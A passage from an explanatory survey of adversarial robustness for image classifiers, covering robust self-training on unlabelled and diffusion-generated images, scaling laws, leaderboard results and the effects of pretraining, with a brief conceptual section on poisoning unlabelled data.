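The method's robust accuracy fell gradually as the number of labels decreased. On CIFAR-10 it was 51.9% with 2,000 labels and 47.7% with 1,000, still far above the 32.5% from training on 4,000 labels and no other data.

### Why inputs matter more than labels

Most of the robust error of adversarially trained networks comes from correct predictions that an attack can change, and a network can learn to keep its predictions stable without true labels. Training on a pseudo-labelled image teaches the network to give the same answer when the image changes slightly, even if the pseudo-label is wrong.

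On SVHN, an ordinary network trained on the core set reached 96.6% standard accuracy. Adding the other images raised this to 97.1% with pseudo-labels and 98.2% with true labels. In ordinary training, pseudo-labels therefore gave about a third of the improvement that true labels gave, compared with 96% of the improvement in robust accuracy under robust training.

Uesato and colleagues tested the explanation by deliberately corrupting the pseudo-labels, using 4,000 labelled and 16,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images. In some runs they replaced labels at random. In others they took the pseudo-labels from networks trained on as few as 500 images, which made consistent errors, as real classifiers do. Random errors had little effect on robust accuracy up to a rate of 20%, and even with half the labels wrong it fell by less than 10 points. Consistent errors had little effect up to a rate of 23%, and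 at 48% robust accuracy was still 6.3 points above the best method without unlabelled data. In ordinary training, by contrast, each additional point of consistent label error reduced standard accuracy by about 0.78 points.

The second network copies some of the first network's systematic mistakes, but that result suggests the gain in stability outweighs the damage.

Although stability needs no labels, training without pseudo-labels has worked less well on CIFAR-10. Virtual adversarial training, an older semi-supervised method, penalizes changes in the network's own predictions around unlabelled images. Carmon and colleagues adapted it to their threat model and trained it on the same 500,000 images. It reached a robust accuracy of 56.5%, only about two points above their own TRADES run and six below robust self-training. Uesato and colleagues also found that online targets, which come from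 the network as it trains, did clearly worse than fixed ones on CIFAR-10 when unlabelled images were plentiful, though about as well on SVHN.

The likely reason is that a network can resist every attack without learning to classify images, by assigning the same probabilities to all of them. When Uesato and colleagues used neither pseudo-labels nor a constant copy of the weights, the network learned to assign equal probability to all ten classes on the unlabelled images, and its test accuracy stayed close to random guessing. Pseudo-labels rule out this solution. They also come from a network with 96% standard accuracy, so they are better targets than the predictions of a half-trained robust network. Robust training therefore needs at least rough information about the classes.

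### More images or more varied copies?

Carmon's group also tried two popular forms of data augmentation, which enlarges a dataset by altering its labelled images. Cutout blanks out a random square of each image, and AutoAugment applies combinations of changes to colour and geometry. In ordinary training, AutoAugment raised the same network's standard accuracy from 96.0% to 97.4%, a larger gain than 500,000 pseudo-labelled images gave.

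The order reversed in robust training. Without unlabelled images or early stopping, Carmon and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 47.5%. Cutout raised it to 51.2%, while AutoAugment barely changed it, at 47.4%. Early stopping alone gave 54.1%, and new unlabelled images gave 62.5%. Other forms of augmentation might still help robustness, since the experiment tested only these two, with settings taken from ordinary training.

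### How many images and how many labels?

Adding more unlabelled images has diminishing returns. In experiments by Carmon and colleagues, 100,000 unlabelled images gave about half the gain of 500,000. With 40,000, robust accuracy was lower than that of TRADES with no extra data, probably because they had not adjusted the training settings for the smaller dataset. They could not test much larger sets because the collection contained few other images of the right classes.

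Ghosh and colleagues repeated the comparison under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 49.2% without unlabelled images, 54.2% with 100,000 chosen at random and 58.6% with all 500,000. A random fifth of the images again gave about half the gain.

Ghosh and colleagues got much better results from a carefully chosen fifth of the images. They looked for images close to a decision boundary, where a small change is most likely to alter the prediction. To find them, they clustered the images by the features that the pseudo-labelling network computes just before its output. They favoured images almost equally far from the two nearest cluster centres and mixed in others farther from any boundary to prevent overfitting. These 100,000 images gave a robust accuracy of 57.8%, less than a percentage point below the full set. On SVHN, a selected tenth of the additional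 images gave 75.2%, compared with 75.3% for all of them and 68.3% for none.

The method saves less computing time than it first appears to. Training took 28.5 hours to reach its best result on all 500,000 images and 14.8 hours on the selected ones. But when Ghosh and colleagues stopped the full run after the same number of training steps as the selected run, it had already reached 57.6%. Selection also doesn't reduce the number of images to collect, because the method must compute features for all 500,000 before choosing among them.

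The method also works with few labels. Carmon and colleagues hid all but 8,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and still matched the robust accuracy of TRADES trained with every label. With 2,000 labels they came within two points of it. The experiment somewhat overstates how well the method works with few labels, because the network that selected the 500,000 images was trained on all 50,000 labels. Someone with only 8,000 labels would probably select slightly worse images. Uesato and colleagues didn't have this problem in their experiments with 4,000 labels, because their unlabelled images came from CIFAR-10 itself.

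Medical images are a more realistic case, because expert labels are expensive. Ghosh and colleagues combined 852 labelled chest X-rays, half of them from patients with COVID-19, with 5,910 X-rays from another collection used without labels. Under a large l-infinity limit of 0.1, the classifier reached a robust accuracy of 58% with all the unlabelled images and 56% with a selected tenth of them. Guessing between two equally common classes gives 50%, so the classifier was still far from robust even with the unlabelled data.

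### How much of the gain survives stronger attacks?

Most of the 2019 figures come from versions of PGD that researchers later considered too weak. Uesato and colleagues already had a stronger attack, MultiTargeted, which tries to push each image towards every wrong class in turn, with 20 restarts per class. They trained networks on the fully labelled CIFAR-10 dataset plus up to 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images.

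| Method | Unlabelled images | Network depth | Twenty-step attack | MultiTargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | none | 34 layers | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| UAT++ | 100,000 | 34 layers | 59.41% | 52.64% |
| UAT++ | 200,000 | 34 layers | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| UAT++ | 500,000 | 34 layers | 58.04% | 48.99% |
| UAT++ | 200,000 | 106 layers | 63.65% | 56.30% |

For networks of the same depth, the best gain over TRADES shrank from 5.1 points under the weaker attack to 0.8 under the stronger one. The reported improvement of almost four points came from a network three times as deep, and TRADES was not trained at that depth. From this experiment alone, it would be unclear whether the unlabelled images or the larger network caused the improvement.

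The AutoAttack results of Ghosh and colleagues are clearer because the network was the same throughout. Accuracy rose 9.4 points from 49.2%, though that starting point may be a little low, given that the somewhat larger TRADES network kept 52.58% accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack. Allowing for that, a gain of six to nine points is a reasonable estimate for 500,000 well-chosen images on CIFAR-10. The same images also increased certified accuracy when combined with randomized smoothing.

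### Irrelevant images

Uncurated data can do harm. In the table above, when the number of images rose from 200,000 to 500,000, robust accuracy fell by about four points under either attack, and standard accuracy fell from 85.85% to 78.34%. Under the stronger attack, the network trained with 500,000 images was less robust than TRADES with no extra data.

Uesato and colleagues attribute the fall to irrelevant images. They had kept only images whose search terms matched a CIFAR-10 class, which left about a million images of dogs but very few of deer and frogs. To reach 50,000 images per class, they had to include images whose class was less certain and repeat some where they still fell short. Carmon's group ignored the search terms and found 500,000 images that helped.

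Irrelevant images may explain only part of the fall that Uesato's group saw, because Carmon and colleagues found adversarial training fairly tolerant of them. They mixed their selected images with random ones from the collection, keeping the total at 500,000. With 80% selected images, robust accuracy was close to its value with 100%, and with 50% it was still clearly better than without extra data. Random images alone brought almost no gain but did no harm. Carmon's group used a smaller network and different training settings from Uesato's, so repeated images or unsuitable settings may also have contributed to the fall.

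Even relevant images can be less useful if they come from a different source. In the test with 4,000 labels, Uesato and colleagues replaced the 32,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images with the same number from their 200,000 web images. Robust accuracy dropped from 54.1% to 48.6%. This was still 16 points higher than without unlabelled data.

More recent evidence suggests that irrelevant images do the most harm when they resemble the relevant ones. In *C-Score*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained semi-supervised classifiers with 40 labelled CIFAR-10 images and 50,000 unlabelled ones, then added an equal number of irrelevant images. They measured only standard accuracy. When the added images came from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset of everyday objects and animals, FixMatch's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 62.5%, and that of its successor, FlexMatch, fell from 79.2% to 64.3%. With images of house numbers,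 FixMatch lost less than a point, but FlexMatch still lost almost ten.

Irrelevant unlabelled images can also cause problems that test accuracy doesn't reveal. When Chen and colleagues added images of house numbers, FixMatch's predictions on the unlabelled images became much more concentrated in a few classes, but its test accuracy hardly changed. The methods they tested revise the pseudo-labels throughout training and start from only four labels per class, so mistakes can reinforce each other. Robust self-training should be less affected, because it fixes its pseudo-labels before the robust network begins to learn and usually has thousands of labels. However, none of these studies measured how similar-looking irrelevant images affect its robust accuracy.

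### Poisoned images

Anyone can publish images on the web, so an attacker may be able to place some in an unlabelled training set. This is data poisoning, which happens before training, whereas an adversarial example is used at prediction time. The attacker does not control the labels, but in semi-supervised learning the model labels the images itself and then trains on those labels.

*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) introduced an attack that exploits this weakness by controlling only 0.1% of the unlabelled data, or 500 images in a set of 500,000. Comparable attacks on supervised learning, in which the poisoned images carry correct labels, need about 1% of the labelled data. Existing defences were poorly suited to the new attack.

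The attack targeted methods that improve standard accuracy, and it may not carry over unchanged to robust self-training. In robust self-training, the network that assigns pseudo-labels learns only from labelled images, so poisoned unlabelled images cannot influence how it labels others. But it is an ordinary network with almost no robustness. An attacker who can approximate it could alter a picture of a cat slightly so that it is labelled "dog", and the robust network would then learn to label that picture and all images close to it "dog". The network that selects images from the web can be fooled in the same way.

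Uesato and colleagues tested how well training tolerates wrong pseudo-labels, but their results offer limited reassurance against poisoning. Their wrong labels were random or came from ordinary mistakes, and they measured average accuracy over the whole test set. A poisoner may want only one particular image to be misclassified, which would barely change that average.

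## Can generated images do the work of unlabelled ones?

Unlabelled web images added six to nine points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the collection they came from is no longer available, and images of the right classes were hard to find even there. Since 2021, researchers have mostly replaced them with images from generative models trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. With enough of these images, adversarial training has beaten the best results with real web images.

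### Diffusion models as a source of images

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training mixes Gaussian noise $z$ into a real image $x_0$, in a proportion that depends on a step number $t$, and adjusts a network $g_\phi$ until it predicts that noise well:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\,\Big\| z - g_\phi\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,z,\; t\big)\Big\|_2^2.$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls towards zero as $t$ grows, so the last steps are almost pure noise. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time. (Certified defences use the same ability to clean up noisy inputs.)

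In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) used the robust self-training of Carmon and colleagues, but replaced the web images with images from DDPM, an early diffusion model. Both DDPM and the classifier that assigned the pseudo-labels learned only from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The classifier had a standard accuracy of 95.68%.

### From 57% to 71%

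Gowal's group had published its first results with DDPM earlier that year, in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021). *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) replaced DDPM with a newer model, EDM, and changed little else. The table compares empirical robust accuracy at 8/255 for two sizes of WideResNet, a common convolutional network.

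| Extra training images | 28 layers | 70 layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.44% | 57.14% |
| 1 million from DDPM | 60.73% | 63.58% |
| 500,000 real web images | 62.76% | 65.87% |
| 100 million from DDPM | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| 50 million from EDM | 67.17% | 70.69% |

DDPM images were clearly less useful than real ones. Matching half a million web images took up to 200 times as many generated images and longer training, and the larger network's standard accuracy was still lower, at 88.74% compared with 91.10%. Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023) report in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process* that generating 100 million DDPM images takes more than 99 GPU-days.

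EDM needs only about 20 denoising steps per image, and its images are closer to real ones than DDPM's are. Researchers measure this closeness with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). They pass real and generated images through a fixed image-recognition network, summarize each set of outputs by its mean and covariance, and calculate the distance between the two summaries. On CIFAR-10, EDM's FID was 1.97 and DDPM's was 3.17, although people cannot see the difference.

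The better generator made networks much more robust. At the same network size and training length, 50 million EDM images gave 4.6 points more robust accuracy than 100 million DDPM images, and standard accuracy rose to 93.25%. In the smaller network, 1 million EDM images and 400 epochs of training did as well as 100 million DDPM images and 2,000 epochs, where an epoch means 50,000 training images, real or generated. Wang and colleagues had picked that million from 5 million, keeping the images that an ordinary classifier scored highest, so selection may explain part of the gain. They also used EDM to generate images of a given class, so they didn't need pseudo-labels.

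The effect of the number of images is harder to judge because training length changed too. The larger network reached 65.54% with 1 million EDM images and 400 epochs, 67.92% with 5 million and 800, and 70.69% with 50 million and 2,000. The smaller network did slightly better with 20 million images and 2,400 epochs than with 50 million and 1,600.

Data augmentation was more useful than Carmon's group had found. Rebuffi and colleagues combined it with weight averaging, which uses a running average of the network's recent weights at test time. With CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, the combination raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 60.07% without any extra images. With a million DDPM images in the training set, augmentation added only 0.6 points, for a total of 64.20%.

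### What can a generator trained on the same images add?

A generator trained on 50,000 images learns what cats and trucks look like only from those images, but it can produce new examples consistent with them. Adversarial training needs such examples because it overfits without extra data. Wang and colleagues found that images generated by EDM eliminated this overfitting.

Generated images can replace unlabelled ones only if they are more than copies of the training set. To check this, Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 images from each of several generators and found each image's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the other generated images. They measured distance using the features of an image-recognition network. With a perfect generator, the nearest neighbours would be split evenly between the three groups. The robust accuracies below are for the 28-layer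 network with a million images from each source.

| Source | Nearest to a training image | Nearest to a test image | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fitted to each class | 0.1% | 0.2% | 117.6 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 12.0% | 12.1% | 26.4 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 15.0% | 14.8% | 13.8 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.1% | 27.2% | 2.6 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 29.3% | 29.2% | 3.2 | 60.73% |

DDPM's images resembled test images, which were not used to train the model, as often as they resembled training images. This suggests that the model had learned something general about the ten classes. When Gowal and colleagues instead blended pairs of training images, 90% of the results were closest to a training image, which may be why such blending does little for robustness. They caution that the distance used in these comparisons is only a rough measure of similarity.

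Even the Gaussian samples, which are shapeless coloured blurs, seemed to help a little. Adding one blur for every four real images raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points, though ten training runs without extra images varied with a standard deviation of 0.39 points. Gowal and colleagues explained the gain by considering a network of unlimited capacity, which needs only three things from its extra data: correct labels on realistic images, almost no images that fool the labelling classifier, and some chance that every kind of realistic image appears. Real networks do better with realistic images because their capacity is limited.

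Generated images can help even when their labels are quite poor. DDPM images raised the larger network's robust accuracy to 59.83% even when their pseudo-labels came from a classifier that was only 74.47% accurate. Uesato and colleagues had found a similar tolerance for poor labels with web images.

Generated images can replace the real ones in the final training step. Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches, on different mixtures of real and EDM images. Its accuracy under a forty-step attack was 56.9% after training on real images alone and 73.6% after training on generated images alone. The best mixture, with 90% generated images, raised the second figure by 0.2 points.

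For a small dataset, generated images are a poor substitute for more real data, because the generator also needs enough real data to train on. TinyImageNet has 200 of ImageNet's classes at low resolution, and robust accuracy on it was 21.56% without generated images. Adding a million images from an EDM trained only on TinyImageNet raised this to 23.40%, while using an EDM trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.30%. Most of that larger gain came from training the generator on real images outside TinyImageNet's training set.

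### Is realism what matters?

StyleGAN2 had a better FID than DDPM in the table above, yet its images gave 2.6 points less robust accuracy, so a lower FID does not guarantee higher robust accuracy.

Ouyang and colleagues showed why in the Gaussian model, where the two classes have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$. Suppose that every entry of $\mu$ is larger than the attacker's limit $\epsilon$. The attacker can then shrink each entry by $\epsilon$, and the most robust linear classifier has weights proportional to $\mu - \epsilon\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. With enough generated data, self-training learns the direction of the generated class means. The best generated classes therefore have means

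$$\pm\, c\,(\mu - \epsilon\mathbf{1}), \qquad c > 0,$$

and the robust error falls as $c$ grows. Ideal training data would thus differ from real data in two ways: it would play down features that an attacker can easily cancel, and it would keep the classes further apart. Huang and colleagues also doubt that realism is the main reason diffusion images help, and mention evidence that these images are easier to classify than real ones.

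Within a single family of generators, though, FID predicts robustness well. The best evidence comes from the scaling laws of Bartoldson and colleagues.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from the resources used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, using nearly every image just once. They varied image quality by changing the generator or the number of denoising steps. With $N$ for the number of parameters and $D$ for the number of training images, their main formula can be written as

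$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+\text{FID})^{-p}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+\text{FID})^{q}.$$

The fitted values are $A=6.69$, $B=9.89$, $E=0.48$, $a=0.24$, $b=0.23$, $p=0.28$ and $q=0.16$. Here $L$ is the TRADES loss on attacked test images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. The third remains however large the network and dataset become, and it is higher when the images are worse. Worse images also make the second term smaller, so adding more of them helps less.

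A second fit converts loss to accuracy under a forty-step attack, which is usually about a point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx 1.258 - 0.750\,L.$$

Both formulas can be applied to Bartoldson and colleagues' best model, which had 366 million parameters. It trained on 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million different generated images, with one real image for every seven generated ones. The best generator's FID was 1.65.

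| Source of the predicted loss | Loss | Cost in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Limited network size | 0.06 | 4.4 points |
| Limited number of images | 0.08 | 5.6 points |
| Imperfect images | 0.08 | 6.1 points |
| Remaining loss | 0.48 | about 10 points |

The total is close to 0.70, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 74%. The measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%, and the standard accuracy was 93.68%.

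The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and dataset size. The two should grow at about the same rate, so Wang and colleagues' 267-million-parameter network was too large for its dataset. With the same computation, a 79-million-parameter network trained on more images reached 71.59%, almost a percentage point higher than theirs. Another network, trained without any real images, reached 71.7%.

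With unlimited computation, the formula predicts a ceiling of about 84% for images of current quality and about 90% for perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, even with perfect images, reaching human accuracy would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. That is some 700 million times the computation used for their best model.

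These are very long extrapolations. Nobody has trained on generated images with an FID of zero, and another formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to their runs gives a remaining loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the ceiling to about 87%. The laws also cover only WideResNets. Wu and colleagues reached 74.97% with a large vision transformer trained on about as many samples in total but only 50 million different generated images. Better architectures can therefore beat the predictions for a given dataset, though that result is still far below the ceiling.

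*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 existing models, trained in the ordinary way on 1.2 million to 22 billion real images, against visible changes such as coloured masks, blur and altered artistic style. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a 3.2-point drop in the attacks' success rate, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a 13.4-point drop. Larger models tended to have more training data, so these figures do not cleanly separate the two effects. The attacks were also not tailored to each model using its gradients, so the result does not contradict the scaling laws for CIFAR-10. The results do suggest that robustness improves slowly when the only change is more images, and some models trained on carefully selected data did better than others trained on far more.

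### Attacked images that no longer fit their label

A ceiling below 100% makes sense if some attacked images look like another class. AutoAttack fooled the best model of Bartoldson and colleagues on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 classified the attacked versions and rated their confidence as low or high. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four chose the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the human raters chose the same wrong class.

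The often-quoted figure of 10% is a rounded estimate of human error on the full test set. It assumes that people would classify all the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, which would give them an average accuracy of 90.46%. The 727 invalid images make up only 7.3% of the test set. Part of the difference is ordinary human error, since the raters also misclassified some of the unaltered pictures. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49% and the human average 96.46%.

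The match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling of 90% is suggestive, but it may partly be luck, because there were only three raters, all from one research team, and the ceiling depends on the formula used. The share of invalid images also depends on the network under attack. Earlier work found that images made to fool robust networks are more likely to fool people too, so the share could change as networks improve. Weaker attacks can also produce invalid images during training. In one example, the ten-step training attack made a horse look partly like a dog, but the image was still labelled "horse".

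### The current record

As of April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' model led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard with 73.71% robust accuracy. MeanSparse, a modified version of that model, was second because a stronger attack had reduced its accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%. Its apparent improvement over the original therefore came from hiding gradients. The figure of about 75% for the best current result now depends on Wu and colleagues' transformer, which the leaderboard does not list.

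Models trained on generated images hold most of the top places on the list. The best entry that relied on real web images instead, Rebuffi and colleagues' 2021 model, was eleventh with 66.56%. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench still ranked Wang and colleagues' 2023 model first, with 42.66%.

### Learning from the generator's features

All these methods use only the diffusion model's finished images. Huang and colleagues also use its internal features, the lists of numbers the network computes while removing noise. Among the robust models on RobustBench, they had noticed a weak tendency for the more robust ones to have features more like those of a diffusion model. They then tested whether increasing this similarity would improve robustness.

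Their method, diffusion representation alignment, adds a term to adversarial training. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, the classifier processes the attacked version $\hat x$ and produces features $h(\hat x)$. A frozen diffusion model processes the original image with a little noise added, $x_t$, and produces features $d(x_t, y)$. A small extra network $g$ translates the first set of features so that the two can be compared. The loss is

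$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}} - \lambda\,\cos\big(g(h(\hat x)),\; d(x_t, y)\big), \qquad \lambda = 1.2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}}$ is the adversarial training loss, here TRADES, and $\cos$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The classifier thus learns to give an attacked image features similar to those the diffusion model gives the clean one. After training, $g$ and the diffusion model are no longer needed, so predictions cost nothing extra.

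| Network | Generated images | Robust accuracy without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, 34 layers | none | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| WideResNet, 28 layers | 1 million | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| WideResNet, 28 layers | 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 66.41% | 67.68% |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.31% | 72.03% |

The standard accuracy of ViT-B/2, a mid-sized vision transformer, also rose in the last row, from 94.35% to 95.13%. Its robustness to l2 perturbations of 0.5, which training had not included, rose from 72.00% to 73.68%. Huang and colleagues also found gains on ImageNet.

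The l-infinity gain from alignment was largest without generated images, which suggests that the features and the images partly provide the same information. Longer training can achieve about as much as alignment. Doubling the epochs for the 28-layer network with a million images gave 63.96% without alignment, and Wu and colleagues had reached 72.52% with ViT-B/2 by training three times as long. But alignment lengthens training on CIFAR-10 by only about 4%, and standard accuracy was higher with alignment in both comparisons.

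The benefit might come from training on noisy images, which could make any network's features more stable. To test this, Huang and colleagues took the encoder half of the same diffusion architecture and trained it as an ordinary classifier on equally noisy images. It was about as accurate as a simple classifier built on the diffusion features. But when they aligned the 28-layer network to its features, using a million generated images, robust accuracy was 62.62%, 0.7 points lower than with no alignment and 1.5 points lower than with the diffusion features. Aligning to these features also made the network more sensitive to fine detail in the image. Learning to reconstruct the image therefore seems to matter, since training on noise and classifying well were not enough to make the features a useful target.

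The diffusion model's training images also matter. Features from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general-purpose image generator not fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, raised robust accuracy from 63.35% to 63.60%, about a third of the gain from the CIFAR-10 diffusion model.

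## When does pretraining make a classifier more robust?

Huang and colleagues used a pretrained diffusion model only as a guide during training. Researchers more often start the classifier itself from pretrained weights and then fine-tune it on the task. Standard pretraining uses unaltered images. Adversarial pretraining means adversarial training on a large general dataset, and adversarial fine-tuning means adversarial training on the final task. Researchers have tried every combination of these stages and called all of them pretraining, which is why some report that pretraining makes classifiers more robust and others that it makes them less robust. A network needs adversarial fine-tuning to withstand attacks of the usual size. Adding adversarial pretraining helps most when the fine-tuning is short or the task is hard.

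### Adversarial pretraining on ImageNet

Kaiming He and colleagues argued in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018) that pretraining mostly saves time. On tasks such as finding objects in photographs, networks trained from scratch matched pretrained ones if trained for long enough, even with a tenth of the labelled data. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) accepted this for standard accuracy but found it did not hold for robustness.

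They shrank the labelled ImageNet photographs to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR images, and trained a wide residual network on PGD adversarial examples made from them. They then fine-tuned all the network's weights on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, again with PGD adversarial training, for only five epochs at a low learning rate. The adversarial perturbations had a maximum l-infinity norm of 8/255, and the test attack took twenty steps.

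| Training | CIFAR-10 standard | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 standard | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from scratch | 96.0% | 0.0% | 81.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial pretraining and fine-tuning | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

Robust accuracy rose by 11.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 on CIFAR-100, while standard accuracy barely changed. Hendrycks and colleagues got substantial robustness only when they pretrained with an untargeted attack, which pushes an image towards any wrong class. Pretraining with no attack, or with one aimed at a particular wrong class, gave little robustness.

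The gain on CIFAR-10 is probably smaller than it looks. A much stronger attack with 1,000 restarts lowered the pretrained network's accuracy from 57.4% to 52.9%. The baseline was also weak. Its figures come from Mądry and colleagues' network, which overfitted, and Carmon and colleagues gained more than six points just by stopping adversarial training early. Five epochs of fine-tuning leave little time for overfitting, so part of the 11.6-point gain may come from the short training on CIFAR-10 rather than from pretraining on ImageNet.

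### How ordinary pretraining passes on weaknesses

Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2023) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *ImageNet Pre-training Also Transfers Non-robustness*. On seven datasets, they compared networks trained from scratch with networks given standard ImageNet pretraining and standard fine-tuning. The pretrained networks usually had better standard accuracy but were easier to fool. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 57.33% for the network trained from scratch and 1.34% for the pretrained one.

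A network with ordinary training has no accuracy left at 8/255, so it can keep 57% only against a very weak attack. When Zhang, Sang and colleagues quadrupled their attack limit, accuracy fell to 1.14% for the network trained from scratch and 0% for the pretrained one. Pretraining therefore reduced very slight robustness to practically none. But the pattern was consistent, with the pretrained network doing worse in 26 of 28 further comparisons across four attack settings.

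Zhang, Sang and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining transfers non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. They tested this by computing universal perturbations for the ImageNet network before fine-tuning. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that makes a network give the attacker's chosen answer for most images it is added to. The same perturbations fooled the fine-tuned networks but had little effect on networks trained from scratch, so the fine-tuned networks must have inherited the features that the perturbations exploit.

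They also built a simple dataset of printed letters. For the network trained from scratch, the pattern that made it classify other letters as "A" visibly contained parts of an A. The fine-tuned network's pattern looked like noise, and the network was vulnerable to it from the first batches of training, before it could have learned much from the letters.

The inherited weakness, measured by accuracy lost under attack, was worse when the new task differed more from ImageNet and when the network was smaller. Averaged over the seven datasets, accuracy under the weak attack was 16.7% for the smallest pretrained network and 29.6% for one about eleven times its size.

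The two findings are compatible because they concern different procedures. Zhang, Sang and colleagues also tested the other combinations, and their results under the weak attack show where each finding applies. Pets is a dataset of cat and dog breeds.

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | CIFAR-10 standard | CIFAR-10 attacked | Pets standard | Pets attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 95.44% | 57.33% | 60.62% | 40.23% |
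| Standard | Ordinary | 95.54% | 1.34% | 89.78% | 15.70% |
| Adversarial | Ordinary | 95.78% | 66.10% | 86.02% | 75.44% |
| Standard | Adversarial | 80.68% | 74.53% | 40.28% | 31.56% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 90.88% | 86.93% | 71.52% | 64.49% |

Ordinary training teaches a network to use any pattern that predicts the label, including fragile patterns, and ordinary fine-tuning keeps the fragile ones. Adversarial pretraining removes many of these before the network is trained on the new task, which is how Hendrycks and colleagues could gain robustness from the same source of images.

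On Pets, adversarial fine-tuning after standard pretraining left the network with only 40% standard accuracy, less than half of what ordinary fine-tuning gave. Later work traced this failure to how adversarial fine-tuning begins.

### Pretraining without labels

ImageNet pretraining usually relies on more than a million labels, whereas self-supervised pretraining uses a task whose answers come from the images themselves. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, tried three such tasks: choosing the patch that fills a gap in an image, working out how far an image has been rotated, and putting shuffled pieces back in order. In the adversarial versions, PGD altered the images to make the task harder. The network kept the pretrained weights of its first three blocks and then learned to classify.

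In the main experiments, both stages used only the CIFAR-10 training images, so pretraining added no data. The ranges cover the three tasks, with perturbations limited to about 8/255.

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Standard accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Adversarial | 84.72% | 47.22% |
| Standard | Adversarial | 85.18–86.66% | 50.42–50.95% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 84.50–86.02% | 49.61–51.05% |
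| Adversarial | Ordinary | 93.06–94.79% | 0% |

With full adversarial fine-tuning, the type of pretraining hardly mattered in this experiment. Adversarial pretraining did best on the patch-filling task, which gives the reported gain of 3.83 points. Standard pretraining on the same task gained 3.20 points, and on the other two tasks it did slightly better than adversarial pretraining. Pretraining on images with random noise did about as well, at 50.23% to 51.25%.

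The last row also shows a limit to the results of Zhang, Sang and colleagues. Adversarial pretraining followed by ordinary fine-tuning withstood their weak attack, but none of its robustness remains against an attack of the usual size.

Some of the 3.83 points may again come from overfitting in the baseline. Chen, Liu and colleagues reported each network at the epoch with its best standard accuracy. This was epoch 99 for the network trained from scratch, by which time overfitting may already have lowered its robust accuracy, and between epochs 45 and 60 for those with pretraining followed by full adversarial fine-tuning. *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison with a smaller network and the TRADES loss, and chose the stopping point by robust accuracy. Adversarial patch-filling then reached 49.83%, only about half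 a point above the 49.36% without pretraining.

Jiang's group got a larger gain from contrastive learning. This method makes two randomly cropped and recoloured copies of each image, called views, and trains the network to give them similar features while keeping the features of different images apart. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the feature vectors of the two views and $z_k$ those of other images, the loss for one pair is

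$$\ell = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_1,z_2)/\tau)}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_1,z_2)/\tau)+\sum_k \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_1,z_k)/\tau)},$$

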